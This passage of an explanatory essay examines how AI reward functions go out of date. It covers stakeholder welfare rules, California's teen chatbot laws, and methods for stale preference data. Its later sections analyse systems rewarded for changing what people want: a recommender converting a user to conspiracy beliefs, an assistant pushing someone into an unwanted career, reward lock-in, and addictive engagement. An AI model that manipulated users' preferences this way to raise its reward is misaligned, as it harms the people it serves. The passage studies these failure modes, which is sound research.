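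Keeping the same people in a study for several years would be difficult. In the kidney experiment, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 of them completed all five sessions. If the people who stay differ from those who leave, the remaining answers may no longer represent the public.

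## New stakeholders in deployed systems

A reward based on people's answers could go out of date even if those answers never changed, because the system may start to affect someone whose answers were never collected. That person may be a *direct stakeholder*, who uses the system or works with it, or an *indirect stakeholder*, who is affected by it without using it, such as a pedestrian who has to step around a delivery robot.

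Designers can overlook both kinds. Stakeholders also need not be people. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) includes "any real or symbolic entity" that a system's decisions influence, which could cover a school or a river. Under this broad definition, nearly every deployed system has stakeholders whom nobody consulted, and somebody has to choose whose interests to score.

### How a third party can reverse a choice

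Suppose a driverless taxi company is choosing between two policies. Under policy A, cars pick people up at the nearest kerb, even if they have to stop in a traffic lane. Under policy B, they stop only in marked bays. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how well each policy serves three groups.

| | Riders | Pedestrians | Emergency crews | Product for the first two | Product for all three |
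|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 216 |

*Nash social welfare* ranks options by the product of the parties' scores, which economists call utilities. (The full formula takes the nth root of the product for n parties, which doesn't affect the ranking.) When the company counts only riders and pedestrians, A wins 45 to 36. Once it also counts the fire crews, whose engines get stuck behind stopped taxis, B wins 216 to 45, even though no rider or pedestrian has changed their mind.

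Adding the crews reverses the choice only because A is so bad for them. Among riders and pedestrians, A is ahead by a factor of 1.25, so B can overtake it only if B's score for the crews is more than 1.25 times A's. If A had scored 5 for the crews, it would have stayed ahead by 225 to 216. Adding a stakeholder with mild preferences will often not change which policy is best.

Adding the scores produces the same switch, with A ahead 14 to 12 at first and B ahead 18 to 15 afterwards. But sums depend on the scale each group uses. If riders' scores were out of 20 instead of 10, A and B would tie at 24, while both products would double and B would still win. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention the product's insensitivity to scale as an argument for the Nash rule.

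The Nash rule does depend on where each scale starts. Adding 20 points to both of the crews' scores makes A win by 945 to 936, although the gap between them is still five points. Someone therefore has to decide what a score of zero means. If any group scores zero under a policy, the policy's product is also zero, which amounts to a veto.

### Giving the worst-off more weight

The *generalised Gini function* sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds the results, so the worst-off party counts most. With weights of 2 and 1 for two parties, A scores 2 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 19 and B scores 18. With the crews included and weights of 3, 2 and 1, A scores 22 and B scores 36. Like the Nash rule, the function therefore ranks A higher without the crews and B higher with them.

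The Nash rule and the Gini function can rank a third policy differently. Under policy C, taxis stop at the nearest kerb but move off as soon as a siren approaches. Riders score it 8, pedestrians 5 and crews 6. The Nash rule ranks C above B, by 240 to 216, but the Gini function ranks B higher, by 36 to 35, because C leaves pedestrians worse off than anyone is under B.

The Gini function also leaves the designer to choose the scales and weights. Doubling the scale for riders would put C ahead by 43 to 42. In the original comparison, which left out the crews, weights of 4 and 1 would have selected B by 30 to 29. Vamplew and colleagues describe an extended version that lets designers give priority to particular stakeholders, which makes the choice more explicit.

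When only riders and pedestrians counted, policy A was better than policy C for riders and equally good for pedestrians, so C was not Pareto-optimal. A system that stored only Pareto-optimal policies may therefore have discarded the policy that a new stakeholder needs.

Vamplew and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which each stakeholder has a separate objective, and another in which the objectives are shared values and each stakeholder has a personal formula for weighing them. The second accommodates new stakeholders more easily, provided that the existing objectives cover what they care about. If the taxis already had a score for blocked roads, the company could add the crews by writing one new formula. Otherwise, it would have to add an objective and train again.

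Giving each stakeholder a separate objective soon becomes impractical, since most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives. Vamplew and colleagues note that most research uses between two and four.

### What counts as one party

The taxi example counts each group once, whatever its size. Suppose the city has 1,000 riders, 1,000 pedestrians and 10 crew members, and the company adds up individual scores instead. A gets 14,010 points and B gets 12,060, so A wins even though the company has consulted the crews. Multiplying the 2,010 individual scores also favours A.

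One reason to give the crews a whole entry is that their score represents other people's interests, including those of anyone waiting for an ambulance. The company could also give those patients their own entry. The welfare function doesn't determine either of these decisions, even though each can change the outcome.

As with the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the two-party comparison, pedestrians could report 3 for policy A instead of 5, which would lower its product to 27 and make B win. Vineis and colleagues assume that stakeholders report their preferences honestly and leave strategic reporting to future work.

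### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Teenagers are an example of a group that used a system before the rules distinguished them from other users. In October 2025, California enacted SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law covers *companion chatbots*, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. It exempts customer-service bots and some other products.

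SB 243 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. It requires a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users and adds duties for users the operator *knows* to be minors. An operator that never learned its users' ages would therefore have few of these added duties.

In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its written rules for how its models should behave. The first commitment is to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals when they conflict, and another is to treat teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a separate mode for users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under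 18. In this mode, ChatGPT is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

California passed a stricter law, SB 1119, that same month, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors say that ChatGPT had coached him and that families worked with them on the law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the law's text.

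| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections | Users whom the operator knows to be minors | Users found to be under 18, or else all users |
| Time | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Memory of past conversations | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 |
| Emotional attachment | No rule | Reasonable measures against simulated romance, excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance |
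| Parents | No role | They can change the defaults and may receive warnings |

Most of the SB 1119 duties in the table begin on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors but sets no separate date for this. GovBuddy notes that a California law usually takes effect on the 1 January after it is signed unless it sets another date. The old duties therefore appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin, although the suicide protocol for all users remains.

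### Parents and misclassified adults

Counting teenagers as stakeholders also brought in their parents, often as indirect stakeholders. Parents and children can want opposite things from the same conversation, especially if a child tells a chatbot something they haven't told anyone at home. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of SB 1119 is more flexible. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, or both. The operator should not notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify a parent.

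Adults became new stakeholders too, since an age estimate can be wrong. OpenAI uses the teenage mode when it is unsure of somebody's age and lets adults verify that they are over 18. OpenAI published no error rates with either announcement, but a hypothetical service with 100 teenagers among its 1,000 users might correctly identify 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flag 10% of the adults. It would then place 90 teenagers and 90 adults in the teenage mode and leave 10 teenagers in the adult one. A stricter threshold would catch more of those 10 but inconvenience more adults.

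### Settings, filters and rewards

Most of these changes don't change the reward. Time limits, parental controls and disabled notifications are product settings. If a chatbot had learned from its reward to keep people talking, a one-hour limit would end the conversation but wouldn't change what the chatbot did during that hour. An age estimate determines which settings and rules apply. A crisis protocol can run as a filter that checks for signs of danger and triggers a referral.

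OpenAI's *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard* similarly distinguishes the principles for the model's behaviour from "product-level safeguards" such as age prediction. The principles come closer to a new objective because they concern the model's answers. A flattering reply that some adults enjoy may now be wrong for a fourteen-year-old, so a reward model trained only on those adults' choices would rank it too high for the child. But OpenAI could apply the principles by retraining the model, giving it instructions for each conversation or filtering its answers, and neither announcement specifies which it used.

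SB 1119 leaves operators the same freedom. For example, it requires "reasonable measures" against excessive flattery and doesn't mention rewards. The teenagers' case is therefore good evidence that a new stakeholder can make a system's behaviour unacceptable, but weak evidence that companies respond by revising a learned reward.

### Whether the protections worked

There is no good before-and-after measurement of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT before the protections were introduced. Its researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

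In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. Some safeguards worked, but Zhu found problems with age checks, slow enforcement, risky content and purchases within chats. When OpenAI introduced the teenage mode, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but had not yet been able to test it. Their organisation, Common Sense Media, had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after the parental controls came out.

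These tests used different methods, so they can't show how much the risk has fallen. Repeating the same evaluation on successive models would be more informative, and OpenAI says it has started to publish evaluations of its models against standards for under-18s. Independent evidence may take longer. SB 1119 gives large operators with existing chatbots until 1 January 2029 to complete their first child-safety audit, and exempts those with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

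### Who decides which claims count

Teenagers had little formal say in any of this. OpenAI showed its principles to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, before publishing them. SB 1119 requires operators to test their safety features with representative samples of children and parents every two years from 2028. These tests only have to check that people can find and use the features, and nobody is required to ask children whether two hours a day is the right limit.

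Companies had more influence. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the two organisations dropped competing ballot measures on children's chatbots in favour of a joint one, although OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed an earlier bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Days before SB 1119 passed, legislators also narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom before kids AI chatbot safety* reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor that week, but that it is unclear whether he had any part in the amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly.

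The final law lets a child, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue for actual harm. Claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and claims for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Other people can report a safety incident to the operator but can't sue under this law for harm to themselves, so the law recognizes them as stakeholders but gives them weaker rights than children.

Vineis and colleagues offer a more systematic procedure. Designers learn a separate reward for each stakeholder, predict the outcomes of each possible action, and apply several rules for reaching a compromise. The software then ranks those rules on measures such as fairness or accuracy and uses the highest-ranked one for new decisions. In two case studies, the procedure did better on several measures than systems that only predicted outcomes.

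The procedure shows the trade-offs, but someone still chooses the stakeholders and the measures. The designers may even generate a stakeholder's scores artificially instead of asking the stakeholder. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them real influence. They cite critics who want affected people to help monitor, audit and change a system after its launch. That would also let new stakeholders take part, which a single consultation before launch can't do.

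### Bland compromises and contradictory demands

One objection to adding stakeholders is that the system ends up behaving inoffensively but suits nobody. Under SB 1119, for example, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages has to extend the children's protections to everyone, and can't lift the default time limits until it actually knows that a user is an adult. A lonely seventy-year-old could then lose access to a chatbot after two hours because the operator hadn't checked their age.

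Another way to avoid a difficult compromise is to exclude the new group. SB 1119 drops most of its duties for operators that bar children. Excluding children would spare adults the restrictions but deprive teenagers of the benefits. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the company's teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, though the figure is OpenAI's own and the company has an interest in keeping those users.

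When a system can serve people separately, doing so avoids both problems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this without groups chosen in advance. People compare pairs of behaviours, first on each value, such as safety, and then overall. The method learns one shared measure of each value, groups people who weigh the values similarly, and trains a policy for each group. It looks for groups whose weightings fit their members' choices well and differ clearly from those of other groups.

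The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and disagree mainly about its importance, but parents and teenagers, for example, might not agree on what counts as safe. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it only in artificial environments. They note that it needs more data for new people than some alternatives do, which is a drawback when the system has to learn about newcomers.

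Separate policies are also impossible when the same action affects everybody. A chatbot can answer a teenager and an adult differently, but a taxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks it for the rider, the pedestrian and the fire engine alike. A compromise can still serve everyone fairly well if their interests clash only occasionally. Policy C gives riders most of the convenience of policy A and clears the road when a siren approaches, though pedestrians score one point lower than under policy B.

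Some demands contradict each other and can't be sensibly averaged. For example, a chatbot either notifies a parent or doesn't. SB 1119 handles that conflict with conditions about linked accounts, the seriousness of the threat and the risk to the child. A developer could write similar conditions into a reward function, but those conditions would still reflect the parties that the legislature heard from in 2026.

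## What an outdated reward does to behaviour

When people's wishes change but the reward doesn't, a system keeps the policy that suited the old reward. The *loss from an outdated reward* is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in use, both scored by what people want now.

The delivery robot hurries under policy A, gives way to everybody under policy C, and does some of each under policy B. With a weight of 0.7 on speed, A scores 7, B scores 4 and C scores 3, so the robot learns A. If the town later wants a weight of 0.3, A scores 3 and C scores 7. A robot that keeps following A then scores 4 points less than it would under C on every trip, even though it drives as well as it did before.

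A small change in the weight w may cause no loss. At w = 0.55, people would rank C above B, the reverse of their earlier order, so the reward is already outdated, but A is still the best policy and the loss is zero. Below w = 0.5, the loss is 10 − 20w, which is 0.2 points at w = 0.49 and 10 points if nobody cares about speed any more (w = 0).

This measure takes current preferences as the standard, so it counts a system as failing even if people changed their minds for bad reasons. It also requires someone to find out what the current preferences are. An operator who kept scoring trips with the old weights would record 7 points for each one and have no reason to look further.

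### Why old comparisons mislead

A reward model can be outdated even if developers keep adding data. Suppose 80 old comparisons favour a formal answer over a casual one, and 20 new comparisons all favour the casual one. In the pooled data, the formal answer wins 80% of the time, although nobody in the recent group chose it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the formal answer scores about 1.4 points higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards it.

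Developers could instead count each old comparison as a tenth of a new one. The formal answer then has a weight of 8 against the casual answer's 20, which gives an estimate of 8/28, or about 29%. The casual answer now scores about 0.9 points higher.

If people's preferences haven't changed, this weighting loses useful information. The 100 weighted comparisons are only about as informative as 38 equally weighted ones, so the standard error of an 80% estimate rises from 4 percentage points to 6.5. The best weight depends on how much preferences have changed, which developers usually don't know in advance.

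RLHF penalises a chatbot for moving away from its starting model. If that model also learned from old data, the penalty keeps the chatbot closer to the old preferences, so it does not correct for an outdated reward.

### Discounting the past

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this kind of weighting into DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Their method, non-stationary DPO, needs a date for each comparison. It multiplies the usual training penalty for a comparison made at step t by

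γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step counts in full, one made ten steps earlier counts for 60% and one made 45 steps earlier counts for 10%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The method fits the model to preferences at time T without forecasting how they will change. The model then stays fixed, so it can start to go out of date as soon as people begin using it.

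Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss, which they measure in nearly the same way as for the robot. (Their best policy also takes into account the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss is very likely to be at most of the order of

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that determine the policy's choices, and B is the total distance that the ideal policy's parameters move over the period. If B quadruples, the bound doubles, and it takes 16 times as much data to bring it back down. Comparable methods for rewards that never change need only four times as much data to halve their bounds.

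The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons at each step, so more data means a longer history. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows with n and the bound stops shrinking. The guarantee is therefore most useful when preferences shift and then settle.

Son and colleagues trained Llama 2, a small 2023 model, on data with artificial drift. In one experiment, an automatic reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain step out of 100, and a different reward model labelled the rest. The new method and ordinary DPO did about equally well when there was no switch, or when the two reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons. The new method did better when the switch reversed most of the labels and came late, leaving few up-to-date comparisons to learn from. Across the experiments with a sudden switch, its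 accuracy in ranking test pairs was up to 20 percentage points higher.

In another experiment, the data shifted gradually from American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method got more than 60% of the test pairs right, while ordinary DPO got around 55%, not much better than guessing. Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into the prompt, a small test of giving a reward function the date as an input. It made little difference, which is unsurprising because the training data contained no comparisons from the step used for testing.

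Choosing γ is harder outside a laboratory. In a third experiment, Son and colleagues switched the labels from a score for helpfulness to one for safety, and set γ with a formula that includes the date of the switch. A company would seldom know that date, and real opinion rarely changes as abruptly as a switch between two reward models.

### Users whose ratings are reversed

Discounting preferences by age treats all the older ones as equally doubtful, but someone who comes to prefer longer answers still wants them to be true. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only the preferences that have stopped working.

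PEARL does not change the language models, but chooses between answers they have already written. A small neural network predicts how a particular user will rate each answer, and the user then rates only the one they receive. The network also tracks its uncertainty about different features of answers. In similar systems, this uncertainty only shrinks as ratings come in. In PEARL, a rating surprisingly far from the prediction increases the uncertainty again, but only for the features of that answer. The system then experiments more with answers of that kind.

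Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the network on half of the data and then reversed some users' ratings, so that these users' favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the end of the experiment.

| Share of users with reversed ratings | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
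|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network never updated | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Network updated, always picks the top prediction | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

The network that never updated did worse than random choice when three quarters of the ratings were reversed. It still served users whose ratings had not changed well, but it gave everyone else what they now liked least. An outdated reward can therefore be worse than no reward. The failure did not show in the network's predictions, most of which stayed between 0.9 and 1 while the actual ratings averaged about 0.5.

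Ordinary updating accounted for most of the recovery. In the 75% case it raised the average by 0.141, and PEARL added another 0.046. Discarding all old data worked badly. In the 50% case, the best system that learned only from a recent window of ratings scored 0.560, compared with 0.601 for ordinary updating. Son and colleagues found that giving old data less weight helped, but they had thousands of labelled comparisons. Here each choice yields a single rating, so discarding old ratings probably does more harm.

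More initial training also left the network with more outdated preferences to correct. In the 50% case, ordinary updating reached 0.634 when Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used a quarter of the data for initial training, but only 0.592 when they used three quarters.

They also prove that if a model never updates after such a reversal, its total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of decisions it makes. Suppose the delivery company operates in ten equally busy towns and five of them change their preferred weight from 0.7 to 0.3. Until somebody changes the reward, 500 of every 1,000 trips lose 4 points each, for a total of 2,000 points.

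The reversals are much harsher than any likely in practice, since people hardly ever come to love everything they disliked. The recovery also took longer than the table suggests, because the final figures come after ten passes through the same conversations. After one pass, which gave the network only two or three ratings per user, all four methods scored between 0.541 and 0.544 in the 50% case. Real users don't repeat their conversations ten times, so a deployed system might serve them badly for quite a while before it caught up.

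### How far a learning system lags behind

Even a system that never stops learning trails behind people whose values keep moving. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, describes this lag for personal AI assistants with a simple rule:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. The learning rate λ is the fraction of the gap between V and M that the assistant closes at each step.

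Suppose the user's values move by v at every step and the assistant has no influence on them. After one step, the assistant has closed a fraction λ of the old gap, and the user has moved on by v:

gap(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × gap(t) + v

The gap stops changing when the amount the assistant closes at each step, λ × gap, equals v, so it settles at v/λ. If λ = 0, the assistant closes none of the gap, and it grows by v at every step without limit.

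The same rule applies to the delivery robot. If the weight residents want on speed falls by 0.01 a month, and each month the operator moves the weight the robot gives speed a tenth of the way towards it, the robot's weight eventually stays 0.1 above the residents', matching what they wanted ten months earlier.

For most of that time the lag does no harm, because the robot's policy depends only on whether its weight is above 0.5. Once the residents' weight falls below 0.5, however, the robot continues with policy A for ten more months, and the loss rises from zero to 2 points per trip before the robot switches to C. If the operator had left the weight at 0.7, the loss would have kept rising, reaching 10 points by the time residents placed no weight on speed.

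### When the assistant influences the user

An assistant that talks to someone every day may also affect what they value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The researchers simulated 1,000 users, each with their own assistant. At every step, a user's values (V) shift a little at random and move towards those of their social contacts. They also move towards E, the values that would serve the user best under current conditions, at a learning rate w. The assistant adds a pull of α(M − V), where M is its estimate of the user's values. Because M is out of date, the assistant pulls the user towards their past values. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they concede that the term is unusual and that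 α could be seen as a measure of the AI's influence.

The table applies their formulas for steady change to one user, with the simulation's default settings (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05).

| Assistant's pull, α | Distance from the user's values to those that suit current conditions | Distance from the user's values to the assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
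| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

A stronger pull leaves the user further behind the times, but the assistant's estimate fits them just as well as before. Anyone who checked only whether the assistant matched its user would find nothing wrong, and neither would the user. In the simulation, people stop using an assistant that no longer matches them, but at a distance of 0.02 they would still use it more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this a trust trap.

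They also tested a sudden, very large change in conditions. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Users with a strong pull (α = 0.5) kept using their assistants throughout, but were still far from the values that suited them when the run ended 120 steps later. The researchers call this value lock-in. Unlike the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues discuss, it requires no incentive to keep people as they are.

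"Lock-in" slightly overstates this result, because the researchers also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually fade, so the strongly influenced users were still recovering, though slowly. With the default settings, their equations imply that the remaining distance halves about every 14 steps without a pull, every 32 steps with α = 0.1 and every 89 steps with α = 0.5.

The effect does become permanent in the version closest to a fixed reward function, where the assistant's estimate is also biased towards fixed values chosen by its developer. Suppose the estimate settles halfway between the user's values and the developer's, and α is 0.1. Even after conditions stop changing, the user's values end up halfway between the values that suit those conditions and the developer's values, and they stay there because the developer's values never change.

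Lock-in could also slow change across society as a whole if institutions follow public opinion. The researchers call this "double stagnation". Suppose institutions adjust to opinion as fast as individuals learn. Even without any pull from assistants, norms then change at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce. With α = 0.1 they change at a third of that pace, and with α = 0.5 at a seventh.

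An assistant that learns faster does less damage. With α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the distance between the user and current conditions from 0.24 to 0.06. The paper warns, however, that rapid adjustment might make real systems swing back and forth.

The assumptions account for much of this. In the simulation, change is always for the better, so a pull towards the past can only do harm. The researchers acknowledge that in reality such a pull might protect people from a harmful shift, such as an erosion of human rights. They chose α, λ and w themselves rather than estimating them from real users. Their equations make it plausible that assistants could slow changes in values, but the size of the effect is unknown.

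### Does frequent retraining solve the problem?

Retraining brings a reward up to date only if the new model learns from new judgements. So even though AI companies now replace their models every few months, a fixed reward can still last long enough to become seriously outdated.

Suppose a company replaces a random tenth of its comparisons for each release and keeps the rest. Then λ is 0.1 per release, and by the lag formula the reward is ten releases behind, or two and a half years at four releases a year. Replacing all the comparisons would cut the lag to one release, or three months. If the company replaced none of them, the reward would go out of date even with a new model every week.

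*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Amazon's translation service moves to a stronger model, it has to reuse human corrections to an older system's translations. The service handles millions of text segments a month, and collecting new corrections for every model would cost too much. The new model often translates better than even the corrected versions of the old translations.

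Training the new model on these corrections with standard DPO barely changed the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks (−0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error). Dhaipule and colleagues then designed a method that makes both the old translation and its correction less likely, especially the old translation, while protecting the model's own original answer. This method raised the share by 14.9 points. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a similar gain, although the share they judged accurate fell by 3.5 points.

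These corrections were outdated because the translation model had improved, not because people's tastes had changed. They were still useful for style because they replaced formal Sanskrit-derived words with the conversational ones the style guide required. The case is good evidence that a new model can be paired with old human feedback, but it doesn't show that anyone received translations they no longer wanted.

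Developers of open models also reuse old comparisons. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied five public collections used to build many such models, and combined the best material from them into a new collection, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five and produces better models, but it contains no new human judgements.

The material was chosen partly with an existing reward model, which agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of cases in four of the collections. This filtering removes careless labels, but it could also remove a new preference that the reward model had never learned.

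Some developers replace the answers in existing datasets without asking people to judge the new ones. In one training stage described in *Thomson* (2026), openly available models wrote the new answers and an AI judge ranked them. That stage was meant to restore skills that earlier training had weakened, so current preferences probably mattered less. The reward models in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) were trained partly on a 2024 dataset, although the tests included several sets of human judgements published in 2025.

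People are still collecting new human judgements. The French government runs a website where users compare chatbots' answers in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) lists preference training as a direct use of the data. The largest AI companies can also collect ratings from their own users, and some have reported several rounds of RLHF. But Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of leading models don't disclose their preference data. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of it is new, and a recently released model may have been trained on old judgements.

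Fresh ratings have limits too. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that training on ratings given on the spot favours answers that win immediate approval. New data may also have less effect than developers hope. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that early training on example answers largely sets a language model's values and that later training on standard preference data rarely alters them.

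The objection is strongest for slow changes in social values. Even when support for same-sex marriage was rising by 1.7 points a year, a reward two and a half years behind would have been only about 4 points off. Partial updates may be good enough there, but they are much less suitable for a new speed limit, which takes effect overnight, or for a group of people nobody had asked before. If a tenth of the comparisons were made under the new limit and the rest under the old one, the reward model will still mostly score the old speed higher.

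## Why tracking current preferences can go wrong

Keeping a reward up to date is not enough if the system itself changes what people want. A video recommender rewarded for satisfying viewers' current preferences can earn more reward either by finding videos they already like or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### When an action changes the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the world, and one reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which actions can also change the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function. The probability of each new state of the world and state of mind depends on the current ones and the action.

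Every reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen when the person is in a different state of mind. A sober person, for example, can have firm views on what a barman should serve them when they are drunk. Adding state of mind as an input to a single reward function would not settle whether the person's sober or drunk views should count.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual scepticism. The table shows how each version of Bob scores each action.

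| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

When Bob is sceptical, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he will want the system always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

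Suppose the designers score each step by what Bob wants at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Always showing the content earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing earns 10 per step, or 10H in total. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the content earns more over three (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore has an *influence incentive*, meaning that it gains reward by changing what Bob wants.

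Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the system can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another and the effects of its actions are certain. If the average reward per step is higher after the switch than the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence when the horizon (the number of steps the system plans ahead) is long enough. Any reward lost in making the switch is eventually outweighed because the system loses it only once and gains from the higher average at every later step.

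A defender of real-time reward might accept this result, since the change may be good for Bob if he enjoys himself that much. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is harder to defend. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction both before and after the change. Three steps of inaction earn 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence, which the person never prefers, simply because they score everything higher after being influenced.

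### Locking in a bad start

If every step is scored by the person's initial preferences, the system gains nothing from making them easier to please, but it may act to keep those preferences in place. If Bob starts as a sceptic, the best policy leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy content and converts him back if he regains his scepticism. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. It comes from the objective itself, unlike value lock-in caused by lagging assistants. Collecting new judgements may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy content.

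Rewarding an AI system according to people's initial preferences can also give it a reason to change those people. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could push him to become one, and would be rewarded for doing so because his initial preferences approve of it. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

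### Planning fewer steps ahead

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead would leave sceptical Bob alone under real-time reward. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve. But it doesn't prevent clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses the platform its users' trust later. Only a longer horizon accounts for that loss, and Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward the system for getting users addicted, if addiction takes time to develop but then keeps them watching.

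It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the viewing session would last, which also depends on the videos that come afterwards. If engineers keep retraining the prediction model on sessions produced by the latest version of the recommender, each round improves the whole sequence of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, since their predictions contain errors and their users keep changing.

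### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences should count. The table shows what the system should do for Derek and for Bob under each one, assuming Bob starts as a sceptic and the system can plan at least three steps ahead.

| Notion | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Leave alone | Favours changes that raise later scores |
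| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influence | Influence | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Can lock in a bad start |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Relies on natural changes being good ones |
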